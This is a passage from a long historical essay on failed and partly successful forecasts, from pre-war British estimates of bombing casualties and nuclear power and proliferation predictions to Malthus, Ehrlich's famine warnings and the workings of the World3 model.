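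The error in the casualty rate was larger. A ton of high explosive dropped at night on London or another large city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, most of them slightly. The total of 15 to 20 casualties a ton is close to the later Barcelona figure. About 8,200 tons fell on London in 1940 and 1941, so the multiplier of 50 casualties a ton would have predicted 410,000. *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* gives about 93,000. Some of the tonnage was incendiaries, which the multiplier did not cover, so the overestimate was somewhat smaller than this comparison suggests.

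Enemy action killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire war, a tenth of the deaths expected in two months. Flying bombs and rockets, which the pre-war planners had not considered, killed nearly 9,000 of them. Holman's *The expected holocaust* (Airminded, 2008) compares the most pessimistic official assumptions with the monthly record. Those assumptions implied that 168,000 people would be killed or seriously wounded on the first day and more than two million within sixty days. To the nearest power of ten, the expected attack was a hundred times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz.

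The psychiatrists' forecast was even less accurate. In October 1938 eighteen specialists sent the Ministry of Health a report suggesting that mental casualties might exceed physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and similar conditions in six months. Titmuss reports in *Argument of Strain* that the number of patients with neurotic illnesses at hospitals and clinics fell during the raids. Suicides also fell, and drunkenness dropped by more than half. Most people who missed work did so because a bomb had damaged their home, and those whose homes were beyond repair missed about six days.

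Clinic attendance is an imperfect measure, because some frightened people may not have seen a doctor, and others may have been diagnosed as merely tired. Hazel Croft (2016), who studied wartime psychiatric practice, found that doctors disagreed about how much neurosis there was. She argues that deciding which reactions were normal was partly a political judgement. Her work gives good reason to doubt that civilians came through almost unharmed, but it doesn't show that the forecast was right, since millions of people too hysterical to work would have been hard to overlook.

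### What the forecast caused

Ministry of Health officials calculated that they might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry sent local authorities a million burial forms. London's police commissioner asked for 17,000 troops to control the crowds trying to leave. The government distributed tens of millions of gas masks, but Germany never dropped gas on Britain.

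Some of this did harm. When war broke out, hospitals sent sick patients home to make room for casualties who did not arrive. The Spectator (1950) noted in its review of Titmuss that homelessness took the authorities almost completely by surprise. For every civilian killed, thirty-five people were bombed out of their homes, at least for a time. Officials had expected damage to houses, but they had underestimated how much each ton of bombs would do and had thought much more about the dead than about survivors left homeless.

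Ministers were also reluctant to provide deep shelters because they feared that people would panic and refuse to come out. In September 1940 Londoners took over the Underground stations anyway, and the government gave way. At the height of the raids, only about one Londoner in seven slept in a station or other public shelter, and in November 1940 six in ten were still sleeping in their own homes.

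Evacuation was the largest response. Greater London lost 17% of its civilian population between June and the end of September 1939, before any serious bombing. It lost 12% in the year from June 1940, which included the Blitz. More people left in anticipation of bombing than in response to it, though some of the most frightened had already gone by 1940.

Historians disagree about how much the forecast influenced the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers "had to imagine the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London". Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told his cabinet during the crisis that he had flown home along the Thames and pictured a German bomber on the same course. But Chamberlain also had other reasons to want a settlement. The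 army was unready, France was reluctant to fight, and several Commonwealth governments opposed a war over Czechoslovakia. He would probably have sought a deal even without the casualty estimates, though they made it easier to justify. That September, a German air force commander reported that he lacked the means for a decisive air war against Britain.

### Preparation or plain error

Titmuss credits government precautions with part of the gap between the expected and actual casualties. In several South London boroughs in December 1940, about half the people with a shelter close by used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that deaths and serious injuries from a common size of bomb would have been half as high if everyone had taken shelter. These figures roughly imply that a person in a shelter ran about a third of the risk of a person outside one, and that deaths and serious injuries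 were about a third lower than if no one had taken shelter.

If evacuation also removed a fifth of the people at risk, the two measures together would have cut casualties by nearly half (⅔ × ⅘ = 0.53). Without them, the actual rate of 15 to 20 a ton might have been 28 to 38.

The top of that range matches the corrected figure for 1917 and 1918, so preparation may explain much of the difference between the two wars. The comparison is rough, because Londoners took shelter in the first war too. According to The Psychologist, 500,000 people were thought to have sheltered in basements and cellars, in addition to those in the Underground.

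But preparation explains only a small part of the gap between forecast and event. Even doubling Britain's civilian casualties for the whole war, including slight injuries, gives about 590,000, only a third of what the committee expected in sixty days. The rest of the gap came from error, mainly in the multiplier and in the belief that Germany could and would deliver so many bombs so quickly. Fighters and radar, unlike shelters, reduced the number of bombs dropped, and fear of the bomber had helped to get them funded, so to that extent the forecast was self-defeating. Yet Germany did not attempt the expected attack in September 1939. When it did attack London a year later, it used captured airfields much closer than the German bases the planners had assumed, and it still fell far short of their figures.

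Some of the evidence that could have corrected the forecast arrived before the war, including the Barcelona totals. In May 1939, a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona also told the Ministry of Health that he had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness there. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had served on the government's air defence committee from 1924, wrote in *ARP* (1938) that seeing raids in Spain had changed his mind about which bombs were most dangerous and how people could protect themselves.

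But better data did not guarantee a good forecast. In June 1940 two government scientists predicted the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on a typical town, and happened to choose Coventry. According to a later official account, the raid that November exactly confirmed their prediction. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half the assumed number of bombs. If the damage matched the prediction, each bomb must have done about twice the harm the scientists expected.

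### Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo and Hiroshima

The forecasters' best defence is that within a few years bombers could destroy cities on the scale they had feared. In July 1943 British raids on Hamburg started a firestorm and killed roughly 37,000 people in little more than a week. The raids on Dresden in February 1945 killed about 25,000. On the night of 9 March 1945, American aircraft dropped nearly 1,700 tons of bombs on Tokyo, mostly incendiaries, and killed between 80,000 and 100,000 people. This was at least 48 deaths a ton, compared with the 17 implied by the British multiplier, which had seemed absurdly high after the Blitz. At Hiroshima that August, one aircraft dropped one bomb and killed at least 70,000 people.

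The planners of 1937 were therefore wrong about what the German air force could do in 1939, but not foolish to think that bombers would soon be able to burn down a capital. Tokyo's wooden houses made it far easier to burn than London, which is another reason to distrust any single figure for casualties per ton of bombs.

Baldwin's forecast of the consequences was much less accurate. The Royal Air Force dropped 755,531 tons of bombs on Germany, according to *The Case of Diminishing Marginal Returns to the Strategic Bombing of Germany*, and 69% of them fell on cities. The total was more than ten times the weight Germany dropped on Britain. From February 1942, less than a year after the Blitz had failed to break British morale, the force had orders to make the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, its main target. Germans did not rise against their government, and their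 arms production kept growing until mid-1944.

The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians in Europe during the whole war. British officials had expected that many deaths in Britain alone in two months. Japan surrendered within days of the atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war, but Japanese society survived. According to Landau-Taylor, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had each passed their prewar populations within about a decade.

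## Unlimited atomic power and the expected atomic war

Scientists had been discussing atomic energy for forty years when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked out with Ernest Rutherford how radioactive atoms decay, told British army engineers that whoever learned to control this energy would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. In lectures published in 1909, he predicted that the same energy would make deserts fertile and thaw the poles.

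H. G. Wells described both atomic power and atomic war in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel he dedicated to Soddy's lectures. A scientist learns in 1933 how to set off radioactivity at will, and atomic engines go on sale twenty years later. Cheap power ruins the coal industry and throws millions out of work. By the end of the 1950s atomic bombs have wrecked nearly two hundred cities, and the survivors set up a world government.

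Bodanski's *Nuclear Power Development* (2004) credits Wells with guessing the right year for the discovery of artificial radioactivity. The usual date is January 1934, which is still close to his guess. A reactor first generated electricity in December 1951, two years before Wells predicted atomic engines would appear. Some of this was luck, since novelists have proposed many dates. His forecasts of the consequences were much worse. Atomic power did not ruin the coal industry, and the bombs of 1945 did not lead to a world government.

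### Rutherford and Szilard

Rutherford had also been hopeful in 1904, when he predicted that people could get enormous energies from tiny amounts of matter if they could control the rate of radioactive decay, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's 1994 review, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. In September 1933, after years of breaking up atoms, he told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to get power this way was talking "moonshine".

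He had a good reason, since the experiments used far more energy than they released. Experimenters were firing protons at atomic nuclei, which repelled them because both carry a positive charge, and nearly every proton missed.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London from Berlin, read a newspaper report of the speech and was annoyed by it. He had read Wells's novel the year before, and later traced his interest in atomic energy to it. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If an atom of some element released two neutrons when one struck it, those two could strike two more atoms, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

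Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before he knew which element would sustain one, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, ran the first controlled chain reaction.

Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but he should not have ruled out others. Still, in 1933 Szilard could not name an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and a sensible listener would probably have sided with Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus.

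### Too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected famines to end, travel to become fast and safe, and people to live far longer.

In 1980 an industry group argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which joins light atoms, and not fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. The AEC's fusion research was still secret in 1954, so he could not have named it. *Too Cheap to Meter*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the phrase, makes a convincing case against this reading. The staff suggestions for the speech in Strauss's papers were about the AEC's fission work. A few days after the speech, reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he said that power too cheap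 to meter might be "close at hand". When he could finally discuss fusion, in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. A note in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* adds that the fusion reading would hardly make the forecast more accurate.

The electricity industry disliked the phrase from the start. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, for example, free fuel cuts the bill by only a fifth, because the rest pays for power stations, wires and staff.

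Strauss compared electricity with water, which many households then bought at a flat rate, so he did not quite say that it would be free. A flat rate makes sense when extra use costs the supplier almost nothing. Uranium is cheap enough for that, but when customers use more electricity at busy times, the utility has to build more power stations, and reactors are expensive to build.

Strauss told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, so critics are unfair when they treat the phrase as the industry's promise. But the government had its own reasons for enthusiasm. NRC historians write that in the early 1950s officials saw little immediate need for atomic electricity but feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. In *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the historian Daniel Pope quotes David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, who admitted in 1963 that determination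 to prove the atom had a peaceful use had led to excessive advocacy.

### A thousand reactors by 2000

Early official forecasts of nuclear capacity were cautious. In 1962 the AEC projected 40 gigawatts (GW) by 1980, roughly the output of 40 large reactors, and the country had a little over 50 GW that year. Orders then surged, partly because General Electric and Westinghouse were selling complete plants at a fixed price, and at a loss, to create a market. A review of 1967 in Resources noted how consistently the AEC had raised its long-range projection.

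The forecasts for the year 2000 peaked in the early 1970s and then fell quickly:

- 1972: 825 to 1,500 GW
- 1974: at least 850 GW
- 1975: at least 625 GW
- 1979, before the Three Mile Island accident: 340 GW

The first figure is an AEC forecast reported by Gielecki and Hewlett. The low cases for 1974 and 1975 come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the last figure comes from GAO, the auditing office of Congress. In 2000 the United States had 104 reactors with a total capacity of about 98 GW. As of March 2026 it had 94 (EIA, *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States*), with almost the same total capacity.

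Much of the error had nothing to do with reactors. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, explains that nuclear forecasters usually began with a forecast of all electricity generation and then estimated the nuclear share. American power stations generated about 1,860 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 1973, and demand had been growing by about 7% a year. President Richard Nixon predicted that year that reactors would supply half the nation's electricity by 2000. Suppose that both were right and that reactors produced on average 70% of their maximum output:

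1,860 × 1.07²⁷ ≈ 11,560 TWh of electricity in 2000

half of that ≈ 5,780 TWh from reactors

5,780 TWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.7) ≈ 940 GW

This is only a reconstruction, but it falls inside the AEC's range. In fact, the country generated about 3,800 TWh of electricity in 2000, a third as much, and reactors supplied a fifth of it instead of half. Together, these two errors made the forecast about seven and a half times too high (3 × 2.5). The rest of the gap arose because reactors had improved by 2000 and were producing nearly 90% of their maximum output, so fewer were needed.

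Forecasters of total energy use made the same mistake. Lane collected forecasts that assumed historical growth would continue, and they averaged 192 quadrillion British thermal units for 2000. He thought 120 to 150 more likely, but the actual figure was about 99. One forecaster had fitted a curve through 56 earlier projections, but if most of them had extended the same trend, averaging them could not show that the trend was about to change. It changed when energy prices rose in the 1970s and people adapted by using less.

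Utilities also found it much harder to pay for reactors. They spend most of the money years before they sell any electricity, so interest matters a great deal. A billion dollars borrowed at 10% grows to $2.1 billion in eight years, the AEC's standard schedule for a reactor in 1974, and to $3.1 billion in twelve. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) describes how inflation and falling demand hit utilities at the same time in 1974. By the end of that September, they had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine.

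In the Pacific Northwest, a 1968 plan called for 20 large power plants by 1990, most of them nuclear. A group of public utilities started five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original estimate. In 1983 the agency behind the project defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

Utilities blamed regulators for much of this. Pope replies that most studies found the cost of regulation largely justified by safety and security, but even a justified cost makes a plant more expensive. A better reason to doubt the utilities' account is that the AEC saw many of the same cost problems at large coal plants, which did not need a reactor licence.

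Accidents came too late to be the main cause. No reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978 was finished, and Three Mile Island happened in March 1979. The accident led to stricter rules, which kept several existing plants shut until they complied, and it may help explain why even 340 GW was too high. GAO calculated in 1979 that if the government issued no more construction permits and utilities finished every plant that already had one, capacity would reach 152 GW. Capacity stopped at about 100 GW, so utilities abandoned many plants they had permission to build.

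France shows that Nixon's forecast of the nuclear share was technically possible. It had few fossil fuels of its own, and a single national utility built reactors to a standard design. The reactors have at times supplied 70% or more of the country's electricity, but French households still pay according to how much they use.

### Snow's bombs and Kennedy's nuclear powers

In December 1960, when only a few commercial reactors were running, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow warned American scientists about the bomb. His speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, said governments could restrict nuclear weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, and accept some risk. Without an agreement, the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join it. In that case, Snow called it a certainty that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

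Snow predicted that nuclear bombs would explode within a decade through "accident, or folly, or madness". A single bomb going off by mistake at an air base would have fulfilled this prediction, although people often remember it as a prediction of nuclear war.

It is hard to say whether Snow's condition was met. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty in August 1963, and Kennedy told a news conference that more than 90 governments had signed it by 12 September. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and France and China did not join. The world's stock of warheads rose from about 20,000 in 1960 to nearly 40,000 in 1970. Snow had expected China and "several other states" to have bombs within six years. China tested one in 1964, but the other states did not have bombs by the end of that period. Snow's argument was about the number of weapons and the number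 of states that had them, and the treaty did nothing to reduce the number of weapons. A defender can still say that the forecast no longer applied once the treaty was signed.

Snow called his conclusion a statistical truth, but he gave no figure for the risk from each weapon. If there were 30,000 weapons for ten years, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of exploding by accident in a year, the chance of at least one explosion would be 95%. At one in a million, it would be 26%. Nobody in Snow's audience could have known which risk was closer to the truth, and engineers were also working to lower it. In January 1966, an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, but there was no nuclear explosion, because the bombs were designed to prevent one in such an accident.

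In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 six countries had tested a bomb, and Israel had probably built one without announcing it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them.

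Kennedy's warning is more likely than most to have helped prevent what it predicted. The danger was real, since by most counts about thirty countries have at least explored building a bomb. His government worked for treaties partly because of this fear, and in 1968 the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections, which gave each some assurance that its neighbours were not building them either.

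It is harder to show that the treaty was enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Alliances probably mattered as much. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Sweden had no such alliance, yet it abandoned its plans in the 1960s. Some governments decided that a bomb would cost too much and make them less safe. Snow was roughly right that a dozen or more states would be able to make bombs within about six years, but most of the countries that could have built one chose not to.

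Deterrence is the usual explanation for why nuclear-armed states have not used their bombs on one another, since a leader who expects retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that memories of the Second World War would have kept the great powers at peace even without nuclear weapons, a claim no one can test by experiment. Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents. To make retaliation credible, governments kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made any false alarm more dangerous.

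### What eighty quiet years can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. How much this says about the danger depends on how high one thought the danger was. If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, the chance of getting through eighty years is:

| Risk per year | Chance of eighty years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.02% |
| 3% | 0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 9% |
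| 1% | 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 92% |

Eighty years without nuclear war are about 2,000 times as probable if the yearly risk is 1% as if it is 10%, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favour 1% by about 2,000 to 1. The same eighty years are only about twice as probable at 0.1% as at 1%. The record therefore nearly rules out a constant risk of 10% but hardly helps to choose between 1% and 0.1%. That choice matters because a yearly risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of nuclear war within a century.

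The record is weaker evidence against forecasts for shorter periods. If the chance of war is 10% a year, there is a 35% chance that a decade passes without one, so someone who gave that figure only for the 1960s was not clearly wrong. Snow was wrong because he said war was certain.

The risk has surely not been constant either. If it was 10% in each of the twelve most dangerous years and 0.2% in each of the other sixty-eight, the chance of avoiding atomic war for all eighty years was about 25% (0.9¹² × 0.998⁶⁸). Eighty years without atomic war are strong evidence against a high average risk, but they are compatible with several years of great danger.

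### Who is left to count

Survivorship may weaken even this conclusion. If 10,000 copies of the world started in 1945 with a 10% yearly risk of nuclear war, about two would get through eighty years without one. With a 1% yearly risk, about 4,500 would. If every nuclear war killed everyone, historians in the two surviving worlds would have the same peaceful record as historians in the 4,500, and nobody would be alive in the other worlds to record anything else. On this view, we can't use the record to tell which risk our own world faced. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper.

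Critics reply that our being alive after eighty years of nuclear weapons is itself some evidence that the danger was low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a similar case, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and they all miss. The prisoner could not have noticed anything if they had hit him, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, so the dispute is partly philosophical.

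The effect is at full strength only if a war leaves nobody alive. Suppose a war leaves one person in ten alive. If the yearly risk is 10%, about 0.2% of the people alive at the end across all 10,000 worlds live in a world that had no war. If the risk is 1%, about 89% do. Even someone who accepts the first argument should then favour the lower risk by about 400 to 1, instead of 2,000 to 1. If a war leaves only one person in a thousand alive, the ratio drops to about 6 to 1.

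It therefore matters how deadly a nuclear war would be, but the forecasts are untested. In 1950 Szilard publicised the idea of a cobalt bomb, designed to spread long-lasting radiation. Ben Landau-Taylor points out in Palladium that nobody built one and that weather would spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the earth. He also dismisses nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine, partly because smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the upper atmosphere sooner than models predicted. But sunlight did heat that smoke and lift it higher, which is the first step in the theory, and the smoke stayed up for months. His doubts about human extinction are reasonable, but the evidence is too thin to rule out a very large famine.

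For Snow's forecast, survivorship hardly matters. A single accidental explosion in the 1960s would have left nearly everyone alive to read about it.

### The false alarm of September 1983

A warning can be sound even if the disaster doesn't happen. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

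It is hard to know how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. But suppose there were five such alarms during the Cold War, each with a 5% chance of ending in war. The chance that all five would pass safely would be 77% (0.95⁵). Peace would have been the most likely result, but anyone who warned of a serious danger would still have been right, because the chance of war would have been 23%.

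The same arithmetic can count against an alarmist. If there had been a hundred such alarms, each with a 5% chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war would have been only 0.6%. A long list of harmless alarms is therefore evidence that operators usually catch the error and that the risk from each alarm is well below 5%. To estimate the danger, a forecaster needs to know how often alarms occur and how many more safeguards would have had to fail each time. Petrov's judgement was one of those safeguards in 1983, and he later said that he had never been sure the alarm was false.

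## Famine and exhausted resources, from Malthus to The Limits to Growth

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus (1766–1834) thought population growth would keep most people poor, however much their machines or governments improved. He was answering two optimists, the Marquis de Condorcet and William Godwin. Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote a sketch of human progress in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from the revolutionary government. He expected inequality to shrink and saw no fixed limit to the length of human life. Godwin, an English radical philosopher, thought that in a just society, half an hour of manual work a day from each person might meet everyone's needs. He pointed to mills, weaving engines and steam engines and asked who could say where such improvement must stop.

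Both men had considered population. Condorcet thought that any food shortage was far off and that by then people would choose to have fewer children. Godwin thought that most of the earth's usable land was still uncultivated and that sexual desire might fade.

### Malthus's arithmetic

Malthus replied in 1798 with *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. He argued that unchecked population grows by doubling, while food grows only by steady addition. He put Britain's population at 7 million and supposed that it could double every 25 years, as he believed the American population had. He also supposed that every 25 years British farmers could raise annual food output by as much as the island produced in 1798, an assumption he considered generous.

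| Years from 1798 | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus predicted that gains in workers' living standards would not last. If workers became better off, they would have more surviving children, and the larger population would bring wages back down. He thought hunger, disease, war or late marriage would hold the population down all along, so he did not predict that 77 million Britons would be starving in 1898.

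Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, while workers' real wages roughly doubled. By 1901 the country imported most of its wheat, much of it from North America, whose land Malthus had left out of his calculation for the island. British couples had also begun to limit their families, as Condorcet had expected. Malthus had not counted on contraception, which he regarded as a vice.

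### The growth that the economists missed

Malthus described the past well. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley calls the economies before Malthus's time organic, because nearly everything people made depended on plants. Wool needed pasture, and iron needed charcoal from forests, so industry competed with food production for a fixed amount of land.

David Ricardo explained in 1817 how population growth would end economic growth. Suppose that a farm worker and his family live on 6 sacks of grain a year. On the best land he grows 12 sacks, which leaves 6 for the farmer's profit. As population rises, farmers have to use land where a worker grows 9 sacks, and then land where he grows 7. Farmers compete for the better fields and bid up the rent until they all make the same profit as on the worst land, which is now 1 sack per worker. When the worst land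 in use yields only 6 sacks per worker, profit disappears and nobody has a reason to invest. Economists call this the stationary state.

A new method that raised every yield by half would lift the worst land from 7 sacks to 10.5 and bring profit back up to 4.5. Ricardo's school accepted that trade and better techniques might postpone the stationary state but still regarded it as inevitable, according to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics. Some historians think the classical economists placed it so far in the future that it may have been only a device for analysis. But Wrigley writes that Adam Smith, Malthus and Ricardo all dismissed the possibility of what later became known as the industrial revolution.

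Smith and Ricardo knew about the new machines. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, seven years before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*, and Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his own book in 1821. But they missed that coal had loosened the limit set by land. By 1850, replacing the coal burned in Britain with firewood would have taken a forest larger than England and Wales.

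The change was also slow. British income per person grew by well under 1% a year around 1800, little enough for a bad harvest to hide. The base rate also supported the economists' view, because every earlier period of growth had ended, most recently in the Netherlands. Ricardo did not have the century of growth that Keynes extrapolated from in 1930. Wrigley thinks the real puzzle is why growth did not stop this time.

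The best economists of the period reasoned carefully from all the evidence they had and missed the largest economic change since the invention of farming. Godwin came closer, but he also speculated that people might become immortal, so it is hard to credit him with better judgement. In at least this case, it would have been a mistake to dismiss a forecast of transformation because nothing like it had ever happened.

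### The famines of the 1970s

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich revived Malthus's argument and added a date to it. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens by predicting that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Reason quotes the passage in a hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

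By most counts, famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, chiefly in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. War and the Khmer Rouge government caused much of the hunger in Cambodia. Even if Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" meant only two hundred million, his number was several dozen times too high. The world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. A young population can lower that rate without anyone being healthier, so life expectancy is a better measure. It rose from 57 years to 73, according to Reason.

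The forecast looked more sensible in 1968 than it does now. India's monsoon had failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country relied partly on American wheat. A famine in China had killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, though government policy caused it and few outsiders knew its scale. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls Ehrlich's warnings overstated but plausible at the time. Even then, the demographer Ansley Coale implicitly criticized the book in his 1968 address to the Population Association of America, according to *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*.

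One might expect falling birth rates to explain the error. Women had about five children each on average in the late 1960s and have about 2.3 today, a decline that Bongaarts (2009), in *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, counts among the extraordinary demographic changes of the period. But this decline came too slowly to affect the 1970s. World population was growing by about 2.1% a year when Ehrlich wrote:

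3.5 billion × 1.021¹² ≈ 4.5 billion in 1980

3.5 billion × 1.021⁵⁸ ≈ 11.7 billion in 2026

The world's population was 4.4 billion in 1980 and has since reached 8.3 billion. Smaller families have greatly slowed its growth, but the population in 1980 was nearly as large as Ehrlich could have expected. He was wrong that the world could not feed that many people.

*Population decline*, a review by reproductive biologists, quotes a 1971 speech in which Paul Ehrlich predicted that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a group of impoverished islands with some 70 million hungry people. It had about 59 million people in 2000, and its doctors were worried about obesity. Ehrlich also said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Even money implies a probability of 50%, which is far higher than the base rate for a country like England disappearing within thirty years.

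### Short wheat

Farmers fed the extra people mainly by getting more grain from each field. Traditional wheat grows tall, and when farmers fertilize it heavily, the heavy ears pull the stalk over and much of the crop rots. From 1944 the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug worked in Mexico on disease-resistant wheat, and in the 1950s he crossed it with a dwarf variety from Japan. The new plants had short, stiff stalks that stayed upright under heavy fertilizer, and they put more of their growth into grain. They also tolerated different day lengths, so they could grow far from Mexico. Breeders in the Philippines released a similar short rice in 1966.

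India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed from Mexico that year. The first very large crop came in the spring of 1968, the year of Ehrlich's book, and the Indian post office issued a stamp to celebrate it. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 24 million in 1971. People later called the combination of new seed, fertilizer and irrigation the Green Revolution. World cereal yields have risen from about 1.4 tonnes a hectare in 1961 to about 4 today. *Has the world survived the population bomb?* (Lam, 2023) finds that food production per person rose in every major region between 1960 and 2011, while the world's population grew from 3 billion to 7 billion, and that food production has kept growing faster than population since.

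The gains came with environmental damage, including depleted groundwater in northern India and fertilizer runoff in rivers. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops could provide enough food for about three decades, but that the success would not last unless population growth slowed. He shared much of Ehrlich's worry but disagreed with him about what could be done in time.

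Ehrlich's defenders sometimes say that his warning prompted the effort that averted the famines. Borlaug had been breeding wheat for more than twenty years when the book appeared, so it cannot have started the work, though an older fear of overpopulation did help to attract money for it. Ehrlich also cannot take credit for the effort's success, because he predicted that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

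The alarm influenced policy on births. In 1966 President Johnson sent wheat to India on condition that it speed up its family planning campaign, according to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*. During the state of emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indian officials sterilized millions of people, many of them under threat of losing pay, housing or rations. Demsas (2026) points out in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich had wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments for a compulsory sterilization campaign there. The coercion rested on the false claim that no milder measure could work in time. Families in Brazil and Thailand became much smaller over the same decades without compulsion.

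### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a slower and more careful case. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, officials and scientists. They built a computer model, World3, that simulates the world from 1900 to 2100.

World3 consists of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, like the water in a bath, and flows are the rates at which it is added to or reduced. The main stocks are population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. Births add to the population, for example, and deaths subtract from it. A feedback exists when a stock affects its own flows. Factories produce the machines that equip more factories, so capital tends to grow faster and faster.

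Resource depletion works against this. In an economy with 100 machines, for example, 5 might wear out each year. If none were needed for mining, the economy could build 10 new ones a year.

- With 5% of the machines in mining, it builds 9.5 and loses 5, so it grows.
- With 50% in mining, it builds 5 and loses 5, so it stops growing.
- With 70% in mining, it builds 3 and loses 5, so it shrinks.

World3 treats all non-renewable resources as a single stock. The team drew a curve to set the share of capital needed to extract them. The share stays at 5% until 40% of the resources are gone, then rises to 10% when half are gone and 50% when 70% are gone. Much of the model's behaviour depends on how steep that curve is.

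Delays turn a slowdown into a collapse. Pollution in World3 takes about twenty years to cause harm. If emissions grow by 4% a year, they will have more than doubled (1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.2) by the time today's emissions take effect. Population also keeps rising for decades after conditions worsen, because many young people have yet to have children.

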